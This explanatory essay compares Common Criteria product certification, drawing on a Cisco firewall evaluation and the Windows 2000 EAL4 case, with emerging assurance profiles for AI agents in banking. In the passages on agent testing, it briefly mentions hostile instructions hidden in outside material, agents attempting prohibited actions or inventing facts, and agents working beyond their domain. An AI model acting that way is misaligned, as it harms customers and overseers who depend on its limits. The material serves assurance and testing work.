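# What the Common Criteria record predicts for profile-based assurance of AI agents

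## How does a Common Criteria evaluation work?

The Common Criteria (CC) is the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 for evaluating the security of information technology products. The name also refers to the certification regime that governments built on the standard. The vendor of a firewall, for example, writes down what the product's security functions do and which threats they counter. A commercial laboratory checks those statements against documents and tests, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The regime dates from the late 1990s, and the products it has certified include operating systems, databases, smart cards and network equipment.

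Several bodies now propose to assure AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, often with little supervision) in a way similar to the Common Criteria. They would use a profile of requirements for each field of use, graded levels of evidence and independent assessors. These proposals are too new to have results, but the Common Criteria has more than twenty-five years of them. Those results are hard to understand without knowing the scheme's vocabulary.

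### Where the standard came from

Governments were buying commercial software whose security they could not easily judge. Common Criteria (2022), the first volume of the standard's current edition, states that many owners of valuable data lack the expertise or resources to assess a product's protections, and do not always want to take the developer's word for them. The US Department of Defense acted early, with a set of criteria known as the Orange Book. It grew out of work at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Bureau of Standards in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and was fairly prescriptive about the protection mechanisms a product needed.

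France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom followed in the early 1990s with ITSEC, a more generic scheme that left the choice of security functions open. Canada published its own criteria in 1993, building on the American ones. A company that sold to several defense ministries now faced several evaluations of the same product. The six governments merged the three sets of criteria into one, mainly to spare vendors this repetition. The merged standard took the European approach. It contains a catalogue of possible requirements, and somebody has to choose from it for each evaluation.

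### The terms

An evaluation examines a Target of Evaluation (TOE), which may be a whole product, part of one, or several together. Examples in Common Criteria include the cryptographic co-processor of a chip and a database application without its remote client software. Everything outside the TOE, including any other parts of the same product, belongs to the "operational environment", which evaluators assume is correct and do not check.

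The catalogue holds two kinds of requirement. Security functional requirements describe what the TOE does, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. Security assurance requirements describe the work that justifies confidence in those functions, such as the design documents a developer must hand over or the tests an evaluator must run. The standard fixes the language of both so that buyers can compare different products' claims.

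Two documents state the chosen requirements. A Protection Profile (PP) states them for a category of products, such as network devices, without reference to any particular implementation. Consumers, vendors, laboratories and academics may all help write one. The vendor writes a Security Target (ST), which states the requirements for a single product. A Security Target may claim conformance to one or more profiles, or to none. Profiles can be extended with add-on modules. For example, a profile for mobile devices and a module for Bluetooth together cover a phone with Bluetooth.

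A full Security Target begins with a "security problem", which consists of the threats, the organization's policies, and the assumptions about how people will use the product. It then divides responsibility for solving this problem between the TOE and its environment, and translates the TOE's share into functional requirements. If the TOE meets its requirements and the environment does its part, together they counter the threats. The evaluation establishes that the TOE meets its requirements, but the buyer is responsible for the environment.

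When a Security Target claims conformance to a profile, the profile determines how closely the two must match. Demonstrable conformance allows a different solution if it is at least as restrictive. Strict conformance requires everything in the profile and permits additions. Exact conformance permits no additions, so every requirement in the Security Target must come from the profile. Exact conformance became part of the standard itself only in 2022, although evaluators had used it for years under addenda to the older edition.

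The last piece is the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), a predefined set of assurance requirements. There are seven EALs, ranked in order in a separate volume of the standard, also cited as Common Criteria (2022). The right-hand column below lists some of what each level adds.

| Level | Official name | Some of the evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests of the product as customers receive it, a check of its manuals, a search for publicly known vulnerabilities |
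| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design description, the developer's own tests, secure delivery |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Tests against the design, security of the development site |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code or its equivalent, development tools, a harder vulnerability analysis |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | Requirements on internal structure, a vulnerability analysis harder again |
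| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of the security policy, the most demanding vulnerability analysis |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The most rigorous specification and design, complete independent testing |

A laboratory can complete an evaluation at EAL1, the lowest level, without the developer's help and at minimal cost. A vendor may add individual requirements to a level, which is where labels such as "EAL4+" come from. The level indicates how deeply evaluators examined a product, not which security functions they examined, so two firewalls at EAL4 can have quite different lists of tested functions.

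### Who does what, and why vendors bother

Each participating country that issues certificates runs a scheme. The American one belongs to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formed in 1997. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the work was divided. The vendor chose one of the ten commercial laboratories then accredited, negotiated a price and paid it to do the evaluation. NIAP approved the laboratories, reviewed their results, published a validation report and issued the certificate, after which the product appeared on a public list.

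At that point, the buyer has to decide whether the evaluated product suits a given system, then integrate it properly and put the whole system through its own approval. That decision is outside the standard's scope by design.

Vendors take part chiefly because an important customer requires evaluation as a condition of sale. NSTISSP 11, a US policy of January 2000 that was revised in 2003, applied to national security systems, which are government systems that hold classified information or involve intelligence activities. GAO reported that from July 1, 2002, any commercial security product an agency acquired for such a system had to be evaluated. The rule also covered products that had security features but a different main purpose. NIAP's certificates satisfied it, as did certificates from other countries in the international recognition arrangement and, for cryptographic modules, a separate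 NIST validation.

The mandate exempted products that agencies had acquired before the effective date, and it let agencies defer compliance case by case, for instance where no evaluated product met the need or used current technology. Evaluated products were optional for civilian agencies outside national security. Vendors told GAO that evaluation had other benefits, including finding and fixing flaws and being able to use one certificate in several countries. Still, a vendor with no government customers had much less reason to pay for an evaluation.

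### One firewall, from profile to certificate

NIAP's *Validation Report Cisco Secure Firewall Threat Defense Virtual 7.4 with FMC/FMCv* (2025) shows how one product went through the process. The product is a firewall that runs as a virtual machine, and FMC is the management console that controls it. Cisco was the developer and sponsor, and Gossamer Security Solutions, a Maryland company, was the laboratory. The evaluation used the 2017 edition of the standard, which differs little from the 2022 edition in the steps that matter here.

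**Choosing the profile.** Cisco's product filters traffic, blocks intrusions and terminates encrypted tunnels (VPNs), so Cisco needed the base profile for network devices (version 2.2e, from March 2020) and a module each for firewalls, intrusion prevention and VPN gateways. The ND iTC, a standing group of certification bodies, laboratories and vendors, writes the base profile. Sweden's defense procurement agency, FMV, runs that country's scheme. Its catalogue entry, *PP-Configuration for Network Device and SSL/TLS Inspection Proxy (STIP)*, marks exact conformance as mandatory for the same versions of the base profile and firewall module. Cisco could therefore choose among the options the profile offered, but could not add security claims of its own.

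Profiles change while products are being evaluated. Six months before Cisco's evaluation ended, NIAP certified a range of Palo Alto Networks firewalls against version 3.0e of the same base profile, so two competing products on the market at the same time had met different versions of the requirements. The base profile reached version 4.0 in November 2025, and version 2.0 of the ND iTC's evaluation activities for firewalls is dated March 30, 2026.

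**Writing the Security Target.** Cisco published a Security Target for the same software on physical hardware, the Firepower 1000 series (Cisco, 2025). It is nearly 140 pages long. It names the exact appliance models and software versions, then lists assumptions, threats and objectives. Next, it groups the functional requirements by the profile or module they come from, which makes them easy to check against the original. About 37 pages then explain how the product satisfies each requirement.

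Many of the requirements are concrete. The virtual firewall must lock out an administrator after too many failed logins and end idle sessions. It must also pad packets with zeros so that data from earlier traffic cannot leak, and drop packets that do not belong to a properly established connection. Its TOE boundary includes the firewall software, the management console and nine named models of Cisco server running a particular version of VMware. Even descriptions this detailed can contain mistakes. NIAP includes the FMC2700 console in its description of the TOE but omits it from the list of evaluated hardware, so the owner of an FMC2700 would have to check the Security Target to learn whether the certificate covers it.

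**Checking the guidance.** Firewalls have hundreds of settings, and only some combinations satisfy the requirements. Cisco wrote two supplementary guides that explain how to set up the evaluated configuration. The laboratory checked whether these guides were adequate and examined no other manuals. NIAP tells customers not to rely on Cisco's ordinary documentation to set up or operate the device as evaluated.

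**Testing the functions.** The network device profile and its modules include test procedures. Gossamer's evaluators ran those tests on the product, including tests for optional requirements, and wrote up the results in a proprietary report with a public summary. They did not need evidence of Cisco's own testing because these profiles do not require it. They relied on the Security Target and the guidance documents for design information.

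**Looking for vulnerabilities.** On March 13, 2025, the evaluators searched two public databases of known flaws. They used twenty search terms, including the product's name, components such as OpenSSH and the Snort intrusion-detection engine, and the processor families in the servers. They found no remaining vulnerabilities. The full analysis is in the proprietary test report, so an outsider cannot tell how much further it went. However, NIAP limits the analysis to "obvious" flaws, which an attacker could exploit with minimal understanding, skill and resources, so nobody specifically searched for less obvious ones.

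**The scheme's review.** Three validators from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that works for the US government, monitored the laboratory on NIAP's behalf. They advised it on technical questions and read successive versions of its evaluation report. Their published conclusions on each part of the evaluation use nearly the same words: the evidence was sufficient, the laboratory had followed the methodology, and its conclusion was justified. NIAP says the validation report draws largely on the laboratory's documents. The validators checked the evaluators' reasoning and procedure, and the report does not indicate that they tested the firewall themselves.

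The final Security Target is dated March 12, the laboratory's final report March 13 and the validation report March 18. The dates are this close together because much of the review had already taken place on earlier drafts.

### What the certificate means

NIAP's one-page *Common Criteria Certificate* for the same Cisco software on another line of hardware, the 4200 series, covers a single release of that software, and only when the customer sets it up the way the laboratory evaluated it. The certificate refers to the Security Target for the requirements. It means that an accredited laboratory found, and the scheme agreed, that one version of the TOE, set up in one of the permitted ways, met the functional requirements in its Security Target. The laboratory checked this to the depth that the assurance requirements demanded.

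That is a real claim, and somebody independent has checked it. It is also much narrower than "this firewall is secure", and the body that sets US policy for national security systems told agencies as much. According to GAO, that body's position was that a place on a list of validated products does not by itself mean a product is secure. For the Cisco firewall, the following all lie outside the claim:

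- Any earlier or later version. A change to the product takes it outside the certificate unless the vendor goes through a further procedure.
- Functions that the profiles do not cover. Cisco's list of exclusions has eight entries, including clustering and the REST API, an interface through which other software can manage the firewall. A customer who switches on the REST API is running something that the laboratory did not test.
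- Flaws that take skill to find, as well as any that come to light later. Common Criteria treats it as probable that users of an evaluated product will run into previously unknown errors.
- The environment. If the administrators are careless or the servers stand in an unlocked room, the assumptions fail and the conclusion no longer follows.
- An endorsement or warranty from the US government. NIAP disclaims both on the first page of the report.

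Under the Common Criteria, a buyer can rely on a certificate's assurance only if three conditions hold. The security problem in the Security Target must match the buyer's own, the buyer's environment must satisfy the stated objectives, and administrators must follow the evaluated guidance when they install and run the product. Checking these conditions can mean reading a 140-page technical document, which the buyer may have wanted a certificate to avoid. Public catalogues make it tempting to skip the checks, since they often list the commercial product by name and not the exact TOE.

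### Two styles of evaluation

Schemes now use two styles of evaluation. In the graded style, the vendor chooses an EAL or a profile specifies one, and a higher level means a deeper examination. In the profile-based style, which the US scheme has adopted in place of levels, the product must conform exactly to an approved profile that also prescribes the tests, and the result is pass or fail. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2024) for the Palo Alto firewalls gives the assurance level as "PP Compliant", where an older certificate would have shown a number.

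Cisco has submitted version 7.4 of its firewall software for evaluation in both styles, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The Security Target for the Dutch scheme, Cisco (2025), claims EAL4+ and does not claim conformance to any profile. Cisco chose the threats, assumptions and functional requirements itself, but revised the document in response to the lab: five of the nine entries in its revision history read "Addressing lab comments". The Dutch TOE also has a different boundary from the American one. It includes only software, with the appliances treated as part of the environment, and it includes the Windows VPN client that the American TOE leaves out.

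The Dutch evaluation requires more depth. EAL4 covers source code and the developer's own tests, and the threats assume an attacker somewhat more capable than one who can exploit only obvious flaws. The American evaluations go further on some functions. The requirements in the Firepower 1000 Security Target include about nine pages on cryptography from the base profile alone, and a separate group on intrusion prevention. The Dutch document has no heading for either among its requirements, and covers encrypted connections under other headings. A buyer who knew only that the Dutch evaluation had reached "EAL4+" and the American ones had no level would probably conclude, wrongly, that the Dutch one was better in every respect, including cryptography.

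## What is an agent profile, and how closely does it resemble a Common Criteria document?

An agent profile is a structured statement of what an AI agent may do in a given field of use, under which controls, and with what evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, the Agent Reliability Profile (ARP). Despite its name, an ARP resembles a Security Target more than a Protection Profile, because it describes one agent rather than a category of agents.

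The proposal is a September 2026 working draft from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium known for its AI hardware benchmarks. The working group responsible for the draft includes several banks, according to MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international body that monitors the financial system. Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, co-chairs the group.

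The group starts from a problem similar to the one that led governments to develop the Common Criteria. Each bank describes its agents in its own terms, so regulators, boards and business partners have to rely on the bank's account of itself. In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk management.

### One deployment at a time

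An ARP covers a single deployment. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by at least its model and version, harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools), list of tools, credentials and roles, operating environment, accountable owner, and the time when all this was in force. If several agents work together, the record must also cover how they communicate and what each may delegate to the others.

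Two banks that buy the same agent from the same vendor need two ARPs, because each bank's settings determine what the agent can reach. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent with credentials for live systems. A vendor's own assessment can serve as evidence in an ARP but cannot replace it. Agents that a bank builds in large numbers on a shared platform can inherit part of their claim from a profile of the platform.

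### The four axes

Nobody can usefully say whether an agent is reliable without first specifying how much it does on its own, where it works, what it is allowed to do and how it is contained. The ARP has an axis for each of these.

The first axis is the autonomy tier, which the authors adapted mainly from the scale for automated driving.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue |
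|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person performs the task | Not applicable |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by entering a tested safe state |

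A further status, U for "unprofiled", marks a deployment whose limits or fallback nobody has specified.

A bank reaches T2 only if its approval log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit the agent's proposals and sometimes reject them. If they approve by reflex, the deployment counts as T3 even with the approval step switched on. The authors suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting harmless but wrong proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They admit that the thresholds for such indicators still need work in the field.

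The operational design domain (ODD), also a term from automated driving, is the context in which the agent is supposed to work. It includes the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases, from complaint handling to margin calls, and the list is expected to grow. An agent should be able to detect when a request falls outside its domain, and then stop, refuse or escalate.

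The third axis has twelve action classes, ordered roughly by how hard an action is to undo and how much damage it can do. Classes A1 to A4 are reading, analyzing, drafting for a person and recommending. A5 and A6 change the institution's own records, for instance by adding a note to a case or closing it. A7 is communication with outsiders, A8 is limited transactions such as blocking a card, A9 is moving funds, and A10 is regulatory filings. A11 covers changes to permissions and infrastructure, and A12 covers creating other agents or giving them credentials. On this axis alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Sensitive data can reverse that ranking, so the ARP also records six "modifiers", including the sensitivity of the data the agent can access.

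Combinations of agents complicate the action axis. One agent may retrieve data, a second construct a transaction and a third submit it, so together they do something none could do alone. The ARP for the whole system has to record the combined action, and testers have to test the system as a unit.

The last axis is the control envelope, the layers of containment around the agent. The catalogue has 55 controls in six layers, ranging from making the model cite evidence or refuse, through caps on transaction values, to a tested kill switch. Sixteen apply only to multi-agent systems or shared platforms, which leaves 39 for an ordinary single agent. The institution chooses controls from the catalogue, and the ARP records which are present, how the institution has configured them and whether anyone has checked that they work. The ARP does not prescribe a minimum set.

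### From a scope to a profile

The authors write the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ the set of permitted action classes, A⁻ the set of prohibited ones, and C the control envelope. The claim is that the agent works reliably within S(D). If the agent operates outside any one of the five elements, the claim no longer holds.

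Each element also implies a test that the deployment could fail. The tier claim fails if the logs show reflexive approval, and the domain claim fails if the agent keeps working after leaving its domain. The action claim fails if the agent's permissions allow action classes outside A⁺. The envelope claim fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

The issued profile adds four things to the scope:

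P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with a record of where each piece came from, which the draft calls provenance. Provenance shows whether each item was measured, checked against the live configuration, taken from a signed document or simply attested, or has no evidence behind it. The profile also has to show conflicts, such as when the bank's policy is "read-only" but the agent's credential allows writing.

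F is the set of floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. An agent that performs very well on average but fails a safety floor gets no profile. V covers validity and consists of a time limit and an invalidation list of changes that void the profile or call for partial retesting. Typical entries are a new use case, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, or a change of model that could alter tested behavior. I records the issuer, deployment, method and signatures.

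A larger "Profile Package" supports the profile and contains the inputs, test definitions and execution records. Its relationship to the profile is like that of the proprietary test report to the published documents in a Common Criteria evaluation.

### Three levels and a flag

The format of an ARP is the same at every level of assurance. What changes is the evidence.

At Level 1 ("Asserted"), software compiles the profile from the institution's documents and settings, and a named owner reviews and signs it. Nobody runs the agent. This level is meant to be cheap enough for a bank to list all its agents.

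Level 2 ("Validated") requires the institution to test its own agent in its own environment. The tests should include routine work, cases outside the domain, broken tools, hostile instructions hidden in outside material, and attempts to make the agent take prohibited actions. Testers repeat the runs because a model can respond differently to the same task.

At Level 3 ("Verified"), a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs the report. Each of the four axes can have its own level, and the profile's headline level is the lowest of them.

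None of this allows a fair comparison between two banks' agents, because each is tested in a different environment. The draft therefore adds a separate benchmark flag, for which an independent assessor runs the agent in a shared reference environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. The results are comparable across institutions, but the reference environment differs from any bank's live systems, so the benchmark is not a fourth level and the flag does not raise the headline level.

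MLCommons had already proposed benchmarks for agents, in a different form. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) rates products on one task at a time, from R0 ("research grade") to R5 ("reliable"). Because covering thousands of tasks would take immense effort, it proposes building each rung's benchmark only after products appear to have reached the rung below. Under the ARP, a bank can use a product's position on such a ladder as evidence about the product when it profiles its own deployment.

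### An agent that sorts money-laundering alerts

The draft's appendix has a worked example. A bank's monitoring software flags transactions that may involve money laundering, and an agent investigates each alert and recommends what to do with it. An analyst then decides. In the notation above, the scope is:

- **T:** tier T2. The agent works through the whole alert, and an analyst must approve the outcome.
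- **O:** retail alerts for two patterns, "structuring" (splitting a large sum into smaller ones to avoid a reporting threshold) and the rapid movement of funds.
- **A⁺:** classes A1 to A4. The agent may read case data, analyze it, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome.
- **A⁻:** making a regulatory filing, closing a case, notifying a customer, freezing an account, contacting a third party, and sharing customer data outside the case.
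- **C:** analyst approval before any outcome, read-only access to customer data, and an execution record that preserves the evidence.

Most of the prohibitions fit one of the twelve action classes. For example, filing is A10 and closing a case is A6. The ban on sharing customer data fits less neatly because it concerns where the data goes more than what kind of action the agent takes.

The example sets four floors. The agent must not attempt a prohibited outcome, filing or customer contact, even if a control would have blocked the attempt. It must not put invented facts in a narrative, must handle customer data properly, and must recognize the edge of its domain at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", for which the example gives no figure. The claim lasts a month at most, and less if the model, tools, covered patterns or controls change materially.

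If an alert looks like structuring but the evidence in the file points to sanctions evasion, which the profile excludes, the agent should stop or escalate. If it recommends an outcome anyway, it has failed to detect the profile's boundary, even if the recommendation is right.

Or suppose that after some months of good recommendations, the analysts begin to approve nearly all of them within seconds. The tier claim would then be false, even though neither the software nor the settings had changed. The triage agent would in effect have become similar to the draft's example of a T3 deployment, an agent that closes low-scoring alerts and escalates the difficult ones. A test of the software alone would miss this, so even an independent assessor would need the bank's approval logs.

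### Counterparts in the Common Criteria

The table sets the main parts of the Common Criteria beside their nearest counterparts in the ARP.

| Common Criteria | Nearest counterpart | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Target of Evaluation | The deployment | Close, although a deployment also includes the operator's own settings and credentials |
| Security Target | The ARP for one deployment | Close |
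| Protection Profile | A domain template | The ARP has a place for one, but no shared template exists yet |
| Catalogue of security functional requirements | Twelve action classes and 55 controls | Partial |
| Functional requirements that the product must meet | Floors, plus the claims in S(D) | Partial |
| EAL1 to EAL7 | Levels 1 to 3 | Loose, since EALs grade depth while the ARP's levels also grade independence |
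| Exact conformance to one Protection Profile | The benchmark flag | Loose, but both make results comparable |
| Accredited laboratory | Independent assessor | Only for Level 3 and benchmarks, with qualifications still undecided |
| National scheme | None | No counterpart |
| Recognition between countries (CCRA) | None | No counterpart |
| Assurance continuity | Invalidation list and retesting | Partial |

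The closest match in the table is with the Security Target. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, emphasizes that evaluators always evaluate products against the Security Target and examine nothing beyond it. Level 2 and 3 testing would work the same way, since S(D) determines the tests. Both documents also list what they exclude. In the triage example, the list of exclusions is longer than the claim itself.

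Unlike a Security Target, an ARP does not describe the security problem, against which a reader can judge whether the requirements are sufficient. An ARP starts from the controls that the institution has chosen and tests whether they are real. The institution and its regulators must decide whether those controls are adequate. A bank could therefore hold an accurate, independently verified ARP for an agent with rather weak controls, provided the agent passed its floors.

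A Protection Profile would normally deal with that problem, because someone other than the claimant writes the minimum requirements. The ARP equivalent would be a domain template, written once for a task such as retail alert triage and shared by every bank that uses an agent for it. Hsu and colleagues do not supply one. They standardize the headings under which a bank describes its domain and leave each bank to fill them in. Two banks with similar triage agents could therefore produce ARPs with identical layouts but different patterns in scope and different thresholds.

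There are signs that shared templates would follow. The paper describes the ban on invented facts as the hard safety floor for the alert-triage domain, which suggests that the ban would apply to every alert-triage agent. The paper also proposes that institutions and domain experts together build a reference domain for the first benchmark. That would amount to a template, but it comes in the last of the program's five phases, and the paper says it will probably be the most expensive and technically demanding item.

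The draft itself cites the Common Criteria's assurance levels (EALs) as a precedent for "graduated assurance", in which evidence of increasing rigor and independence supports the same kind of claim. That description fits the ARP better than the EALs, because an outside laboratory does the Common Criteria evaluation even at EAL1. The ARP's first two levels involve no outsider, and the step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes only who runs the tests. On independence alone, then, Level 3 is the first level comparable to EAL1. The EALs are also a notable choice of precedent because the US scheme has dropped them in favor of exact conformance.

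The ARP has no counterpart to the national scheme, the role NIAP played in the Cisco evaluation. It leaves assessor qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and the possible role of a registry to a later phase. The program is still at an early stage. Its first phase is meant to get two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words, and the ARP describes compiling profiles for real deployments as the next step.

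### Other proposals, by field of use

Several other organizations are working on assurance for agents. Whether they set requirements by field of use matters most for a comparison with Protection Profiles.

TrustX for Finance does so, at least by sector. The Responsible AI Institute (2026), a nonprofit, launched it on June 15 as a successor to a similar program for health care in the United Kingdom. Banks sort their agents into risk tiers based on autonomy, authority, reach and persistence, apply controls in proportion to the tier, and test the agents in a sandbox before production. The institute plans an open registry of classification rules, policies and "agent blueprints", with a shared schema. If the blueprints contain requirements for particular uses, they could become domain templates sooner than anything in the ARP. The institute's first area of work is autonomous commerce and payments.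 The launch announcement describes plans and participants but gives no results.

Singapore's SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore developed with financial institutions and technology companies, is also specific to finance. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is meant for agents that may initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, where software checks that the agent has declared the action and has the authority to take it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 3 paper, stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. It specifies controls and issues no certificates. Hsu and colleagues regard the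 two proposals as complementary, because an ARP declares an agent's limits and a system like SAFR enforces them.

Two research papers come closer to a domain template. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) separates a "Domain Governance Profile", which holds the requirements of a field, from a particular agent's authority. The domain profile grants no permissions by itself, much as a Protection Profile certifies no product. Shajari has tested the design only on simulated trading.

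*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope" that resembles S(D). The envelope consists of permitted actions, domains, safety properties, regulatory constraints and an autonomy level. Tuan and Sanyal then generate tests automatically from an ontology (a formal map of an industry's concepts and rules) and issue a certificate with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

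The pilot covered banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology, and compared 1,800 scenarios, generated with several methods, against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios from the ontology reached 48.3% coverage, against 33.1% for the usual method of inventing user personas. The ontology's advantage over simply prompting a language model was not significant after statistical correction. This is modest evidence that software can help draft domain templates, but with coverage below half, people would still have to write much of each one.

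### Proposals that apply to any field

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the furthest along in practice, with certificates already on the market. Sigman (2026), writing for the audit firm Schellman in *What is AIUC-1?*, says the standard covers six areas of risk, divided by kind of harm rather than field of use: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Like the ARP, AIUC-1 applies to specific deployments. AIUC helps the applicant find and close gaps and tests the system against attacks and errors before an audit. Sigman says the process typically takes four to eight weeks.

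AIUC-1's requirements are general enough to cover products as different as Harvey's legal software and the coding tool Cursor, both of which KPMG mentions in announcing its own certificate. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified.

The supply of assessors is growing too. BSI offers to audit an applicant's policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation as an assessor on November 4. In October the AICPA, the main US accountants' association, joined AIUC in offering a certification for business risk from AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AIUC-1 therefore already has something like accredited laboratories, although the company that wrote the standard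 is also closely involved in the testing.

STAR for AI builds on the STAR registry, where the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists providers' security credentials. The alliance recognizes AIUC-1 certificates there. The entry covers the organization that provides the agents, so a buyer learns that a provider has a certificate but not whether an agent suits a particular job. STAR is a place to find certificates, which is one function of the Common Criteria's public product lists.

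The US government's main effort is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began at NIST in February 2026. Its priorities are security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability between systems, all of which apply across fields of use. They do not include supervising assessors. NIST co-founded NIAP, so it has the experience to help run something like a scheme for agents, but the initiative has so far focused on standards.

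The Common Criteria community has its own proposal, a modular Protection Profile for machine learning systems, which was presented on October 1, 2026, at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome. According to the session summary, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the profile applies vulnerability analysis and conventional penetration testing to AI-specific assets. It takes its definitions of those assets from prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard meant to support the EU's AI Act.

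This is the only one of these proposals to use an actual Protection Profile, but it is "agnostic" by design and covers machine learning in general. It would help establish whether an AI system resists attack, but not whether an agent stays within its authority when sorting alerts or moving money. Modules for particular fields could perhaps fill that gap, as they do for firewalls and VPN gateways.

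### Why the old regime might predict the new one

The Common Criteria and the ARP both replace a vague question about security or reliability with a narrow claim about one configuration. Whatever the technology, someone has to decide what such a claim covers, a change to the configuration puts the claim in doubt, and a buyer has to check whether it covers the intended use. A buyer who looked only at the headline could easily miss that Cisco's certificate did not cover an interface that customers can switch on, or that the triage agent's profile does not cover sanctions evasion.

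The incentives are similar too. The party making the claim benefits from a good result and decides much of what the claim contains. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that institutions and vendors have reason to classify their agents favorably. They propose to classify by evidence and treat unsupported claims as unprofiled, but whether that is enough still has to be tested in the pilots. Relying parties want to spend less on checking, and Hsu and colleagues promote the ARP partly as a way to lower the cost of due diligence.

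MLCommons also argues in its letter that evidence is more credible when the seller has not produced it, and that realistic tests are too expensive for each institution to build alone. Both arguments would be familiar to anyone who has worked on the Common Criteria. The first leads to independent assessors and the second to shared requirements and tests. In both regimes, the people with the expertise to write these requirements and tests often work for the organizations that will have to comply.

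The incentives depend on demand, however. Vendors submitted products to the Common Criteria mainly because government customers required it. MLCommons says that existing AI assurance efforts are small, partly because nobody knows whether regulators will recognize them. If a regulator or a large group of buyers required ARPs at a certain level, claimants and assessors would face pressures much closer to those under the Common Criteria.

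The record is also more informative about some parts of the proposal than others. Its lessons about how vendors draw the boundaries of their claims could apply as soon as banks begin to show ARPs to outsiders. Its lessons about committees that write requirements will matter only once somebody writes domain templates, and its lessons about overseeing laboratories only once there are enough outside assessors to oversee. AIUC-1 may be the first to have enough assessors.

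## Do the people who write profiles ask for the right things?

A certificate shows that a product meets the requirements listed in a profile. If the people who wrote the profile left out resistance to hostile users, a laboratory can test every requirement without learning how well the product resists them. Every certificate under that profile then has the same gap. The best-known case is Windows 2000.

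### The Windows 2000 certificate

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had earned a certificate at EAL4, according to *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), a trade-magazine article that compared certification to the Good Housekeeping seal of approval. SAIC, the laboratory, says in Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification that the project was the most challenging its Common Criteria staff had taken on. The *Overview* also explains that EAL4 is the highest level suitable for products built without specialized security engineering.

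The core requirements came from NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999). Under CAPP, an operating system must identify its users, let them control who can open their files, keep an audit log, and clear leftover data before it reuses storage. NSA wrote these requirements for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and said CAPP was unsuitable where buyers needed protection from determined, well-funded attackers.

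CAPP's detailed assumptions further require that users cooperate "in a benign environment" and that administrators are neither careless nor hostile. Any other computer the system communicates with must be under the same management and follow the same security policy. Opening a web page on an office PC in 2002 would have violated that last assumption. CAPP also contains no list of threats, because NSA derived the profile's objectives from security policies in a Defense Department manual.

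Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that a user who wanted to stay within the evaluation's assumptions could not connect the machine to the internet, run e-mail, or install software from a developer who was not fully trustworthy. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. A higher EAL would only have given buyers more confidence that Windows met those same requirements.

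Some of Shapiro's criticism goes too far. He claimed that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, although source code or its equivalent is part of the evidence at that level. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list post from that November, Shapiro (2002) also asked how anyone could have issued an EAL4 certificate under a profile that set EAL3 as the maximum, but he warned that he might be misreading the profile. NSA chose EAL3 to match a moderate level of risk, which does not obviously make it a maximum.

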